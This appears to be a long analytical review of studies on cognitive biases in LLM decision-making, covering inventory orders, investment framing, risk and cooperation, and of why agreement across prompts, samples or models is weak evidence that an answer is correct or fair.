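*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that sunk costs did influence models that could search for information. Sunk costs shifted the results by 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 8 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while adding generic extra material as a control produced no shift. Anchoring had a larger effect, at 26 points for Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company therefore cannot assume that a current agent will ignore sunk costs just because GPT-4 mostly did so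 in three short vignettes in 2023. The agents faced a different task from GPT-4, so the figures don't show that newer models have become worse.

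## Later tests in inventory, investment and management decisions

Many of the preference problems in the 2023 ChatGPT tests had no correct answer, so changes between settings were hard to judge. Inventory orders are easier to judge, because a tester can calculate the best order and measure how far the model's order is from it.

### Orders that ignore the cost

In the opening newsvendor example, a unit cost 9 francs and sold for 12, and the best order was 75. If the cost falls to 3 francs, the ratio that sets the best order, (price − cost) / price, rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the best order rises to 225. The shop should order more because an unsold unit now loses it 3 francs, while a missed sale loses it 9 francs in profit.

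Liu and colleagues gave both cases to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small open model LLaMA-8B. Each model placed 15 orders in a row and learned the actual demand and its profit after each one. The researchers repeated every condition ten times. The table shows the average orders, with those of people in an experiment from 2000 for comparison:

| | Cost 3 (best order 225) | Cost 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
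| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

People order too little when the margin is high and too much when it is low, which keeps their orders close to the average demand of about 150. The models made the same two errors, but their orders barely changed with the cost. When the cost tripled, the best order fell by 150 units, while GPT-4's order fell by 7 and LLaMA-8B's rose by 11.

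The errors were much more expensive in the low-margin case. At a cost of 3 francs, an order of 182 earns about 980 francs on average, close to the maximum of 1,017. At a cost of 9 francs, an order of 175 loses about 84 francs on average, while the best order would earn 114. All three models' average orders would lose money at this cost, so the shop would do better to order nothing. The average human order would earn about 45 francs.

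A smaller order makes profit more predictable, so a cautious shop would order less than the best quantity in both cases. Caution therefore cannot justify these orders, which in one case were more than twice the best quantity. GPT-4o once ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, and its stated reason was to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization".

The errors were smaller when demand clustered around the middle of the range or had a long upper tail. With the long tail, GPT-4 ordered only 3 units too many in the high-margin case and 28 too many in the low-margin case. Liu and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the shape of demand. A simpler explanation for much of the improvement is that the best orders in these cases were closer to what GPT-4 ordered anyway. Across the six combinations of cost and demand, the best order ranged from 75 to 225, while GPT-4's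 average order stayed between 164 and 182, so it would look accurate whenever the best order happened to be near its usual one.

Feedback did little to correct the orders. In the low-margin case with evenly spread demand, the three models' average errors were between 83 and 100 units. GPT-4's error grew by about 0.8 units per round and GPT-4o's by 0.1, while LLaMA-8B's shrank by 0.4.

Liu and colleagues also write that the biases persist when the prompt includes the formula for the best order, but their figures show a large improvement. In one experiment they supplied the formula and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, a range in which the shop always makes a profit. At a cost of 9 francs, the best order was 975. GPT-4 ordered 980 on average and GPT-4o 976, whereas in the first experiment they ordered 100 and 94 units too many. LLaMA-8B still made large errors, ordering 123 units too few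 at a cost of 3 francs. The formula and the demand range changed together, so this comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

The researchers report a "paradox of intelligence" because the cheaper GPT-4o was more rational than GPT-4. GPT-4o was nearly perfect with the formula. Without it, and with evenly spread demand, the two models were about equally wrong, which weakens the claimed paradox.

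### The same bias in two frames

*AIM-Bench* repeated the exercise with five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B. Each placed orders for 20 rounds, once with the aim of maximising profit and once with the equivalent aim of minimising the shortfall from the profit that perfect foresight would bring. The benchmark measures the pull towards average demand with an anchoring factor, α:

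order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

A model that finds the best order has an α of 0, and one that orders the average demand has an α of 1. In the high-margin case, Gemini showed no anchoring and GPT-4.1 had an α of 0.405. Qwen's α was 0.70 in the profit frame and 0.74 in the loss frame, while GPT-4o's was 1 in the profit frame and 0.925 in the loss frame. DeepSeek-V3's was 1.375, so it ordered less than the average demand when it should have ordered more.

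Changing the frame hardly affected Qwen's and GPT-4o's orders, so both models would pass most framing tests. But if average demand were 150 and the best order were 225, an α of 0.70 would mean ordering only about 173 units under either description. Prompting Qwen to reflect more carefully cut its α to about 0.25 in both frames, removing almost two thirds of the bias. Comparing only the frames would have revealed neither the original bias nor this improvement.

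The two studies had conflicting results on *demand chasing*, which means moving an order towards the previous round's demand. This is a mistake when demand in each round is independent of the last, because the best order then never changes. In the tests by Liu and colleagues with evenly spread demand, GPT-4o moved towards the last demand in 83% to 100% of rounds that followed a large miss, compared with 17% to 38% for people. *AIM-Bench* found that models chased demand much less than people do.

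The measures may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues count how often an order moves towards the last demand, but orders that varied at random would also move that way more than half the time. For example, an unusually high order is likely to exceed demand, and the next order is likely to be lower whatever the demand was. *AIM-Bench* uses the correlation between each order and the previous demand, which would be about zero for random orders.

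Gemini was the best model at the newsvendor problem but amplified swings in demand the most in the beer game, a harder inventory task. In this game, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next firm in the chain, and small changes in customer demand can grow into large swings further up. *AIM-Bench* measures this growth by dividing the standard deviation of demand at one firm by that at the firm it supplies, so a ratio above 1 means the swings are growing. Gemini's ratios were 19 and 29. Letting the firms share information cut Qwen's from 14 to 4 and from 23 to 11.

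A single measure of performance can also hide a bias. In a task where stock carried over between periods and deliveries arrived at unpredictable times, GPT-4.1 and Qwen ran out of stock equally often, in about a quarter of periods. But Qwen held nearly three times as much stock, relative to demand, and its costs were almost twice as high.

### Framing in investment scores

Many investment judgments, unlike inventory problems, have no formula. For CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models. The prompts covered ten investment scenarios and gave the same financial information in positive and negative terms. In one pair, reported in EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), an investment firm was described as keeping 77% of its clients in one version and losing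 23% in the other.

Framing affected scores most strongly and consistently for client retention and for drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its peak. The effects were weaker or less consistent in the other scenarios, which included credit defaults, concentration risk, stress tests and portfolio performance. An analyst who tested the prompts only on portfolio performance could therefore have underestimated how much framing affected the client retention scores.

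Explaining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it. Rewriting the prompt by hand to include both the positive and the negative description worked best, and a separate model that screened and rewrote prompts helped in most cases. But as with the startup advice, stating both descriptions mostly removes the difference between the frames, so it doesn't necessarily make the model better at judging the firm. Whether losing 23% of clients in a year is alarming depends on what is normal for similar firms, and neither description includes that.

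The study covers only OpenAI's models. In a wider study, Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans tested 48 models for 11 biases in financial decisions, according to *AIs Only Human?* (LeCompte, 2026). *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that Sirmans's research contradicts the assumption that models give advisers unbiased answers.

### Does alignment training fix a model's priorities?

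A model may keep giving the same advice in different circumstances because of the training it received before release. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that vendors build value judgments into their models through alignment training, which teaches a model aims such as honesty and avoiding harm. Park also argues that companies cannot remove these judgments with better prompts.

Park wrote 20 short business cases, each with two options. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. Option A is to continue production and monitor the levels, and option B is to stop and find the source. In every case, alignment training should favour option B. Each model answered 50 times under a neutral prompt and under three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding profits, a looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen option A.

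The study includes two versions of the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruct version has also had the later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. The table shows how often each model chose option B, averaged over Park's results for the 20 cases:

| | Llama base | Llama instruct | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
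|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Shareholder pressure | 37% | 79% | 74% | 100% |
| Looming bankruptcy | 32% | 68% | 64% | 95% |
| Competitors chose A | 53% | 96% | 84% | 100% |

Park measures flexibility by *reversals*, cases in which a model chooses B at least half the time under the neutral prompt but less than half the time under pressure. The base version reversed in 67% of the possible comparisons and the instruct version in 9%. Park concludes that alignment makes a model much less able to change its recommendation.

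The averages do not support that conclusion for Llama. The threat of bankruptcy lowered the share of B answers by 17 percentage points in the base version and by about 22 in the instruct version. Shareholder pressure lowered it by 12 and 10 points, respectively. The training changed the model's starting point far more than its response to pressure. The base version reversed more often mainly because its share of B answers began near 50%, where a small change is enough to reverse the majority. Even a model that chose each answer at random with equal odds would reverse in about 44% of comparisons.

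The base version may have been close to guessing. In 17 of the 20 cases, its share of B answers under the neutral prompt was between 36% and 64%, the range that 50 coin tosses usually produce. Its answers were not entirely random, since two of the pressures changed them. But it had no training in following instructions, and Park kept sampling until the model had produced 50 usable letters for each condition. An even split may therefore mean that its answers barely depended on the question, rather than that it rated the options equally.

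Position bias could also have affected the results. Option B always came second, so a preference for the second option would look the same as a preference for safety or honesty. Position alone does not explain GPT-5 mini's choices, because the threat of bankruptcy made it choose A every time in four cases. The effect of position on the neutral answers is unknown because the options were never swapped.

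A second experiment gives better evidence about priorities. Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups, listed in random order, in eight business decisions. The base version put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and the instruct version in 28%. The share of rankings with customers first rose from 8% in the base version to 42% in the instruct version. The base version's answers were clearly not random here, and the instruct version gave shareholders lower priority than the base version did in every decision.

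Later training therefore changed this model's priorities, but the comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible, because the instruct version differs from the base version in both instruction tuning and alignment. The ranking did not include GPT or Claude, so it provides no evidence about their priorities. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for those models because their vendors do not release versions from before this training.

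Park's claim about prompts needs a different test, because the pressures were only one or two sentences long and none told the model to follow a policy the company had chosen. Some of the steady answers may also be correct. In one case, option A is to sell more add-ons that elderly customers often don't need, and a company could reasonably want a model that rejects this under any pressure.

### The same gamble in business, sport and war

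Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, used one set of odds in several settings. Every case offered a guaranteed half point, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two. All three are worth half a point on average. In a merger, the points stood for market share that a company could gain or avoid losing, and in a border dispute they stood for territory. The table shows how often five models, taken together, chose the guaranteed option:

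| Setting | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Naval crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Trade route dispute | 82% | 88% |

People usually take more risk when a choice is described as avoiding a loss. The models did too in the game and the two military disputes, but they took less risk in the career case and changed little in the merger, where no model chose the riskiest option.

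The average change in the merger scenario was small partly because the models moved in opposite directions. Payne scored the options from 0 for the least risky to 2 for the most risky. The loss frame raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.12 for o3, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It lowered the score by 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning. Only the two decreases were statistically significant. At least two of the models therefore became more cautious, although the combined result would suggest that framing has no effect in business.

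The largest change came in the championship game, but it is weak evidence of bias because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the score is level with two minutes left, so even a small guaranteed lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and keeping the gap from growing by half a point would achieve nothing. A coach who wants to win should play safe in the first case and take risks in the second. The career case has a similar problem because only the loss version mentions widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more attractive.

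The military cases are closer to a true change of frame, but they still differ in whether the other state has taken territory or merely created an opportunity. Answers also varied by language: in the gain frame, the models chose to negotiate in 68% of answers to the border dispute in English and 40% of answers to a French translation.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 a purely mathematical version. They rated the options equal in 98% and 100% of answers, under both frames. When forced to choose, they always chose the guaranteed option. Payne concludes that the biases come from the language of the stories. That is plausible, but the models' calculations here treated value as proportional to points, which makes the three options equal by definition, while the stories did not specify how much a second point was worth.

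### Cooperation in different stories

The scenarios in *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) share the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so a player who cares only about their own points should defect.

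Robinson and Burden had a language model write 100 stories for each combination of topic (such as business, sport or politics), relationship between the players (allies, enemies or neutral) and world (real or imaginary). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B read each story twice, once with the labels of the two options swapped, so that a preference for one label could not distort the results.

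GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of stories about allies, 61% of neutral stories and 44% of stories about enemies. The other two models also cooperated more with allies than with neutral players. Favoring allies in this way can be rational. Someone who values an ally's points as much as their own should cooperate whatever the ally does, because the pair earns 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect.

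The difference in cooperation between real and imaginary worlds is harder to justify. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the world was real but 37% when it was imaginary. The other models showed a similar drop. GPT-4o's average was 59% in both kinds of world because changes in the opposite direction elsewhere cancelled out this drop.

Part of the drop could come from the stories. The model that wrote them was given the points but told to leave them out, so the stories describe outcomes in words such as "frustrated" or "a short-term reputation boost". Two stories built from the same numbers could give a reader different impressions of what was at stake. The results show that a model's decisions depend heavily on the story, but they are weaker evidence that it treats identical choices differently.

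### What carried over between settings

Both inventory studies, the risk study and the prisoner's dilemma study tested GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot explain all the differences in the results. GPT-4o tended to order close to average demand in both inventory studies, despite a change of frame and repeated feedback. This tendency nearly disappeared in the experiment that supplied the formula. Every other model in the two inventory studies except Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in GPT-4.1.

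Framing effects differed between scenarios. Gain and loss frames barely changed GPT-4o's inventory orders, made it slightly more cautious in the merger and switched its choice from the safest option to the riskiest in the championship game. Its willingness to cooperate also depended on the scenario. A company that found no framing effect in its inventory prompts would therefore have little reason to assume that its merger advice was also unaffected.

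These findings cover models from 2025 or earlier, though the investment studies may include newer ones. The evidence that later training changed a model's priorities comes from one pair of small Llama models.

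## Why agreement across variants is weak evidence of correctness or fairness

In the inventory studies, changing the frame barely affected some models' orders, even though those orders were far from the best quantity. Framing checks miss such errors because a model can give the same wrong answer to two equivalent versions of a question. They reveal an error only when the answers differ, since at least one must then be wrong.

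### Limits on the error rate

For yes-or-no decisions, the disagreement rate sets limits on the error rate. Suppose a company asks a model about many suppliers in two equivalent wordings, and each supplier is in fact either suitable or unsuitable. The wordings disagree on a share d of the suppliers. For each of these, exactly one wording is wrong, which adds d/2 to the average error rate of the two wordings. For the remaining share, 1 − d, either both wordings are right or both are wrong. These suppliers add nothing if both wordings are always right, and 1 − d if both are always wrong. Therefore

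d/2 ≤ average error rate ≤ 1 − d/2

If two wordings of a yes-or-no question give different answers for 20% of suppliers, the model's average error rate across the two wordings is between 10% and 90%. If they disagree on 2%, it is between 1% and 99%. If they never disagree, it can be anything from 0% to 100%. Greater agreement therefore widens the range of possible error rates equally at both ends. With more than two options, the lower limit is the same, but the upper limit is always 100%, because two different answers can both be wrong.

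Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a related result for pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. If a model accepts both, a tester can tell that it is wrong about one of them without knowing which. But a model that accepts only the false claim is just as consistent as one that accepts only the true claim. The model's answers would be the same whichever claim the tester believed to be true, so without further assumptions, no analysis of the answers alone can show whether the model accepted the true claim or the false one.

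Gorbett and colleagues also measured how many errors such a check misses. They tested 15 open models and looked at false claims that two models both accepted. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of these shared errors. In the rest, at least one of the two models did not contradict itself.

Agreement across wordings is even weaker evidence that a model treats different applicants equally. A model that approved every man and rejected every equally qualified woman under all wordings would have a flip rate of zero.

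### How much a passed check should lower suspicion

A check can still be useful evidence without proving anything, if biased models fail it much more often than unbiased ones. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is biased. It runs a consistency check that 80% of biased models and 90% of unbiased models pass. If the model passes, the probability that it is biased becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 47%

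Passing a consistency test barely lowers the probability that a model is biased, because biased models pass almost as often as unbiased ones. If biased models fail 20% of the time and unbiased ones 10%, a pass lowers the probability of bias from 50% to 47%. A failure is more informative, raising it from 50% to 67%.

These pass rates are illustrative, and real ones could be better or worse. If 95% of biased models and 90% of unbiased ones passed, passing would slightly raise the probability that a model is biased, to 51%. This could happen if bias made a model's answers more stable, for instance by leading it to give the same answer in most cases.

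If the model passed 20 unrelated checks with the original pass rates, the probability of bias would fall to about 9%. Passing 20 rewordings of the same case would lower it less, because whatever makes a model wrong under one wording will often make it wrong under the others.

### Why twenty variants can count as one check

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this overlap with a formula from survey statistics. If k sets of answers have errors with an average correlation of r, then

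effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When variants have correlated errors, their effective number is the number of independent variants whose average would vary as much as theirs. For example, 20 variants whose errors correlate at 0.9 count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent checks. Adding more variants would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.11 here.

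The effect on a pair of yes-or-no answers is easy to calculate. If each answer is wrong in a share p of cases, then

share of cases where both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The table shows what this means when each answer is wrong 10% of the time:

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Answers agree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 89.2% | 5.2% |
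| 0.9 | 9.1% | 98.2% | 9.3% |

If errors in the two answers were independent, a company that acted only when the answers agreed would cut its error rate from 10% to 1.2%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the answers would agree far more often, but the error rate would fall only to 9.3%.

Calculating the correlation requires the correct answers, so a company that has only the model's replies cannot tell which row applies to it.

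### How a model can be stable and biased

A model may have a default answer that depends little on the case, as GPT-4 did with its newsvendor orders. A model that approves nearly every supplier, regardless of what the supplier is like, would also be very consistent across wordings.

A model can also learn something false in training and repeat it whenever the subject comes up. GPT-4.1's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, suggest that such errors can make up much of a model's total. Its average error rate across all wordings was 26.3%, and it got 14.3% of the questions wrong in every wording. Those questions account for more than half of its errors, though its wrong answers to different wordings of the same question may sometimes have differed.

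*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports errors that recurred across prompts written by different people. For an assignment, 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts to test models from the GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. Two or three students usually covered the same question. On 28% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond, every student who tested GPT-4.1 found that at least 80% of its answers agreed but no more than 30% were correct. A minority of these questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

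A bias may depend on something that none of the variants change. Rewording a job application but keeping the applicant's name cannot reveal a bias about names. Repeating a comparison with the options in the same order cannot reveal a preference for whichever option comes first.

### Model judges that repeat biased verdicts

Qwen 3 8B is a clear case of this last kind. It was the most reliable of Norman and colleagues' model judges, but also the most position-biased. Of the 16 judges in their main analysis, only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had both a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 10 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points.

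Most of the reliable judges were therefore not severely biased, but reliability was still a poor guide to which ones were. Norman and colleagues list both scores for 17 judges in an appendix. Seven of the 17 (41%) had a position bias above 5 points, as did four of the eight (50%) with a reliability above 0.95. The highly reliable judges were thus no less likely to have a bias that large than the 17 overall, although the sample is too small to conclude that they were more likely to.

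Reliability was also a poor guide to accuracy. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers with objectively correct verdicts, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a reliability of 0.98, but their chance-corrected agreement with the correct verdicts was 0.29 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemini.

Swapping the order of the two answers was a much better test of a judge's accuracy than measuring its test-retest reliability. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 37% of the JudgeBench pairs when their order changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2%. Across the 17 judges, this flip rate has a correlation of −0.89 with chance-corrected accuracy, compared with 0.32 for test-retest reliability. Part of the difference follows from the error limits above, because a judge that changes 37% of its verdicts must be wrong at least 18% of the time. Judges may also choose by position when they cannot distinguish the better answer,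 so a high flip rate would indicate weak judgment.

So a consistency check can be informative if it changes something that affects weak models more than strong ones. These results come from one prompt template at temperature zero, with the models' reasoning off or minimal, so the figures may differ in other uses.

### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied factual errors that a model repeats. For each question, they generated the model's most probable answer and 15 more answers with some randomness. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, and inconsistent if the answers varied.

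Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. If this pattern holds more widely, comparing repeated answers would catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

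Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could detect these errors. One was *semantic entropy*, which groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. The researchers scored each method by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

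| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only when all the answers agree, so a measure of disagreement has nothing to detect. It can score below 0.5 because the model sometimes varies its answers when it is right. The other two rows are more informative because those methods don't compare repeated answers. Both methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors seem harder to detect in general.

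The study tested only open models from before 2026, on short factual questions. It repeated the same prompt instead of rewording it, so some of the errors might have disappeared under a paraphrase.

### Consistent models and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) report in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* that more consistent models made more mistakes. They measured consistency by whether a model agrees with itself when it produces something and then checks it. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct option, then answers its own question. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

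One study tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For medical concepts such as triage, it compared each model's consistency with how often the model reproduced known mistakes from a doctor-checked collection. The analysis also accounted for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the same concept.

More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116, so a 0.1 increase in consistency goes with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. If one model reproduced 30% of the mistakes, a model with consistency 0.1 higher would be expected to reproduce about 32%.

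The evidence for this association is fragile. The analysis has 440 combinations of model and concept, but most of the relevant variation is between the ten models. Once Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for this, the result was only just significant (p = 0.036), and the 95% confidence interval for the coefficient was roughly 0.07 to 2.16. When they compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer significant (p = 0.66), so a hospital could not use these scores to find the concepts on which its model is most likely to go wrong.

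Much of the association also depended on one of the 12 consistency tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to approve whatever the model is shown. Such a tendency would raise a model's score on tests where the consistent response is "yes", and might also lead it to accept clinical advice that omits a warning. If so, the study would be another example of a default answer that looks like consistency.

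The study is observational and uses one selected set of mistakes, so it doesn't show that consistency causes errors. It also tests agreement between producing and checking an answer, not agreement across wordings. Still, a hospital that chose the most consistent of these models would have had no reason to expect fewer of these mistakes.

### When agreement does track accuracy

The best counterargument is that methods based on agreement often work. *Majority voting*, which samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one, tends to make a model more accurate. Semantic entropy can detect many errors without correct answers to compare against, as it did in Tan and colleagues' tests. Neither method would work if agreement were unrelated to accuracy.

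Both methods work when errors are scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a pricing problem in 40% of runs, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six wrong answers. Each wrong answer appears in only 10% of runs, so a vote over many runs will almost always pick the right one. The disagreement among the wrong answers is also a sign that any single run is unreliable.

If 60% of runs gave the same wrong answer, voting would lower accuracy. A single run would be right 40% of the time, a vote over 11 runs 25%, and a vote over many more runs almost never.

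Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work out how much agreement is enough to guarantee a correct answer. Suppose the most common wrong answer never makes up more than 1/L of all the wrong answers to a question. A wrong answer's share of all answers then cannot exceed 1/L, so any answer with a larger share must be right. For example, if the wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, L is 2 and agreement above 50% guarantees a correct answer. If the wrong answers are all the same, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees a correct answer.

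A choice between approving and rejecting a supplier has only one wrong answer, so wrong responses always match each other, and even unanimous agreement cannot guarantee that the decision is right. An order quantity has many possible wrong answers, but this makes agreement stronger evidence only if the model's errors are spread among them, and GPT-4's errors in newsvendor orders were not spread out in this way.

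To measure L, Khanbayov and Kurban charted the same data in eight styles and asked three models to read each version. A program generated the charts, so the correct answer was known and stayed the same across styles. Where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which corresponds to thresholds of 67% to 75% agreement. These thresholds do not guarantee correctness for every chart, because half of these errors were more concentrated than the median. The models were small and dated from 2024 and early 2025.

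Ding's data show how much the value of agreement can vary in practice. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options. An answer counts as wrong if the most common of the 50 answers was wrong, and the last column follows from the overall error rates:

| Model and prompt | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong at 80% agreement or more | Wrong at lower agreement |
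|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 59% | 39% | about 61% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

Low agreement suggested a wrong answer in all three cases, but high agreement was much weaker evidence of a right answer for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Ding suggests that later training may make a model concentrate on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the study does not test this.

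Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, a maths competition in which the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, and it was higher on AIME for every combination of model and prompt. This fits the explanation that agreement is more informative when wrong answers can vary widely, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

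Some of the agreement on GPQA came from position bias. When Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of them. Fifty runs with the options in a fixed order had made these answers look much more certain than they were.

Newer models show a similar pattern in a smaller test. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement among three extra samples separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with scores of 0.77 and 0.79 for the two models tested, but all three samples agreed with the wrong answer in six of the 17 errors examined.

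Using paraphrases instead of repeated runs catches some of these errors, but a few paraphrases may not be enough. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, retested questions that a model had got wrong, using 30 paraphrases, several instructions and different randomness settings. Even among errors that at least one version corrected, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. If each paraphrase worked independently at these rates, three paraphrases would all fail about 60% of the time. A majority vote would also choose the wrong answer unless the wrong answers varied widely.

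In a simulation with Ding's data, stopping as soon as the answers converged used 60% fewer runs and left the error rate unchanged. A company can therefore save money by stopping when the answers agree, even if agreement doesn't show that the answer is right.

### Agreement between different models

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which limits how much a company gains by asking several models instead of asking one model several times.

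Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

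Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B. This figure and the 60% can both be true, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama model got right, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used questions without answer options, which leave more room for different mistakes. A second model will often avoid the first one's error, but when it also fails, it is likely to fail in the same way.

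Kohli measured the effect of this overlap on a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how the sentences in a pair relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. One hundred people had already judged each pair. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

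Unanimous verdicts were correct more often, at 90.9%. Agreement between models was therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it appeared. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent models with these error rates would have been correct 99.99% of the time. Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings.

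Choosing models from different families helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity and judge whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but both models still accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases within families and 8.9% across them. With the other type, the rate was slightly higher across families. How often two models fail together also depends on how often each fails alone, so if the model from another family is less accurate, its additional errors can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

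Ding found the same overlap between GPT-4.1 and newer Claude models. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they gave the same wrong answer in 10 of 14 cases, about twice as often as their general tendencies to pick certain options would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which could be due to chance.

Shared errors also matter when many companies use models for the same purpose. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with only 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random.

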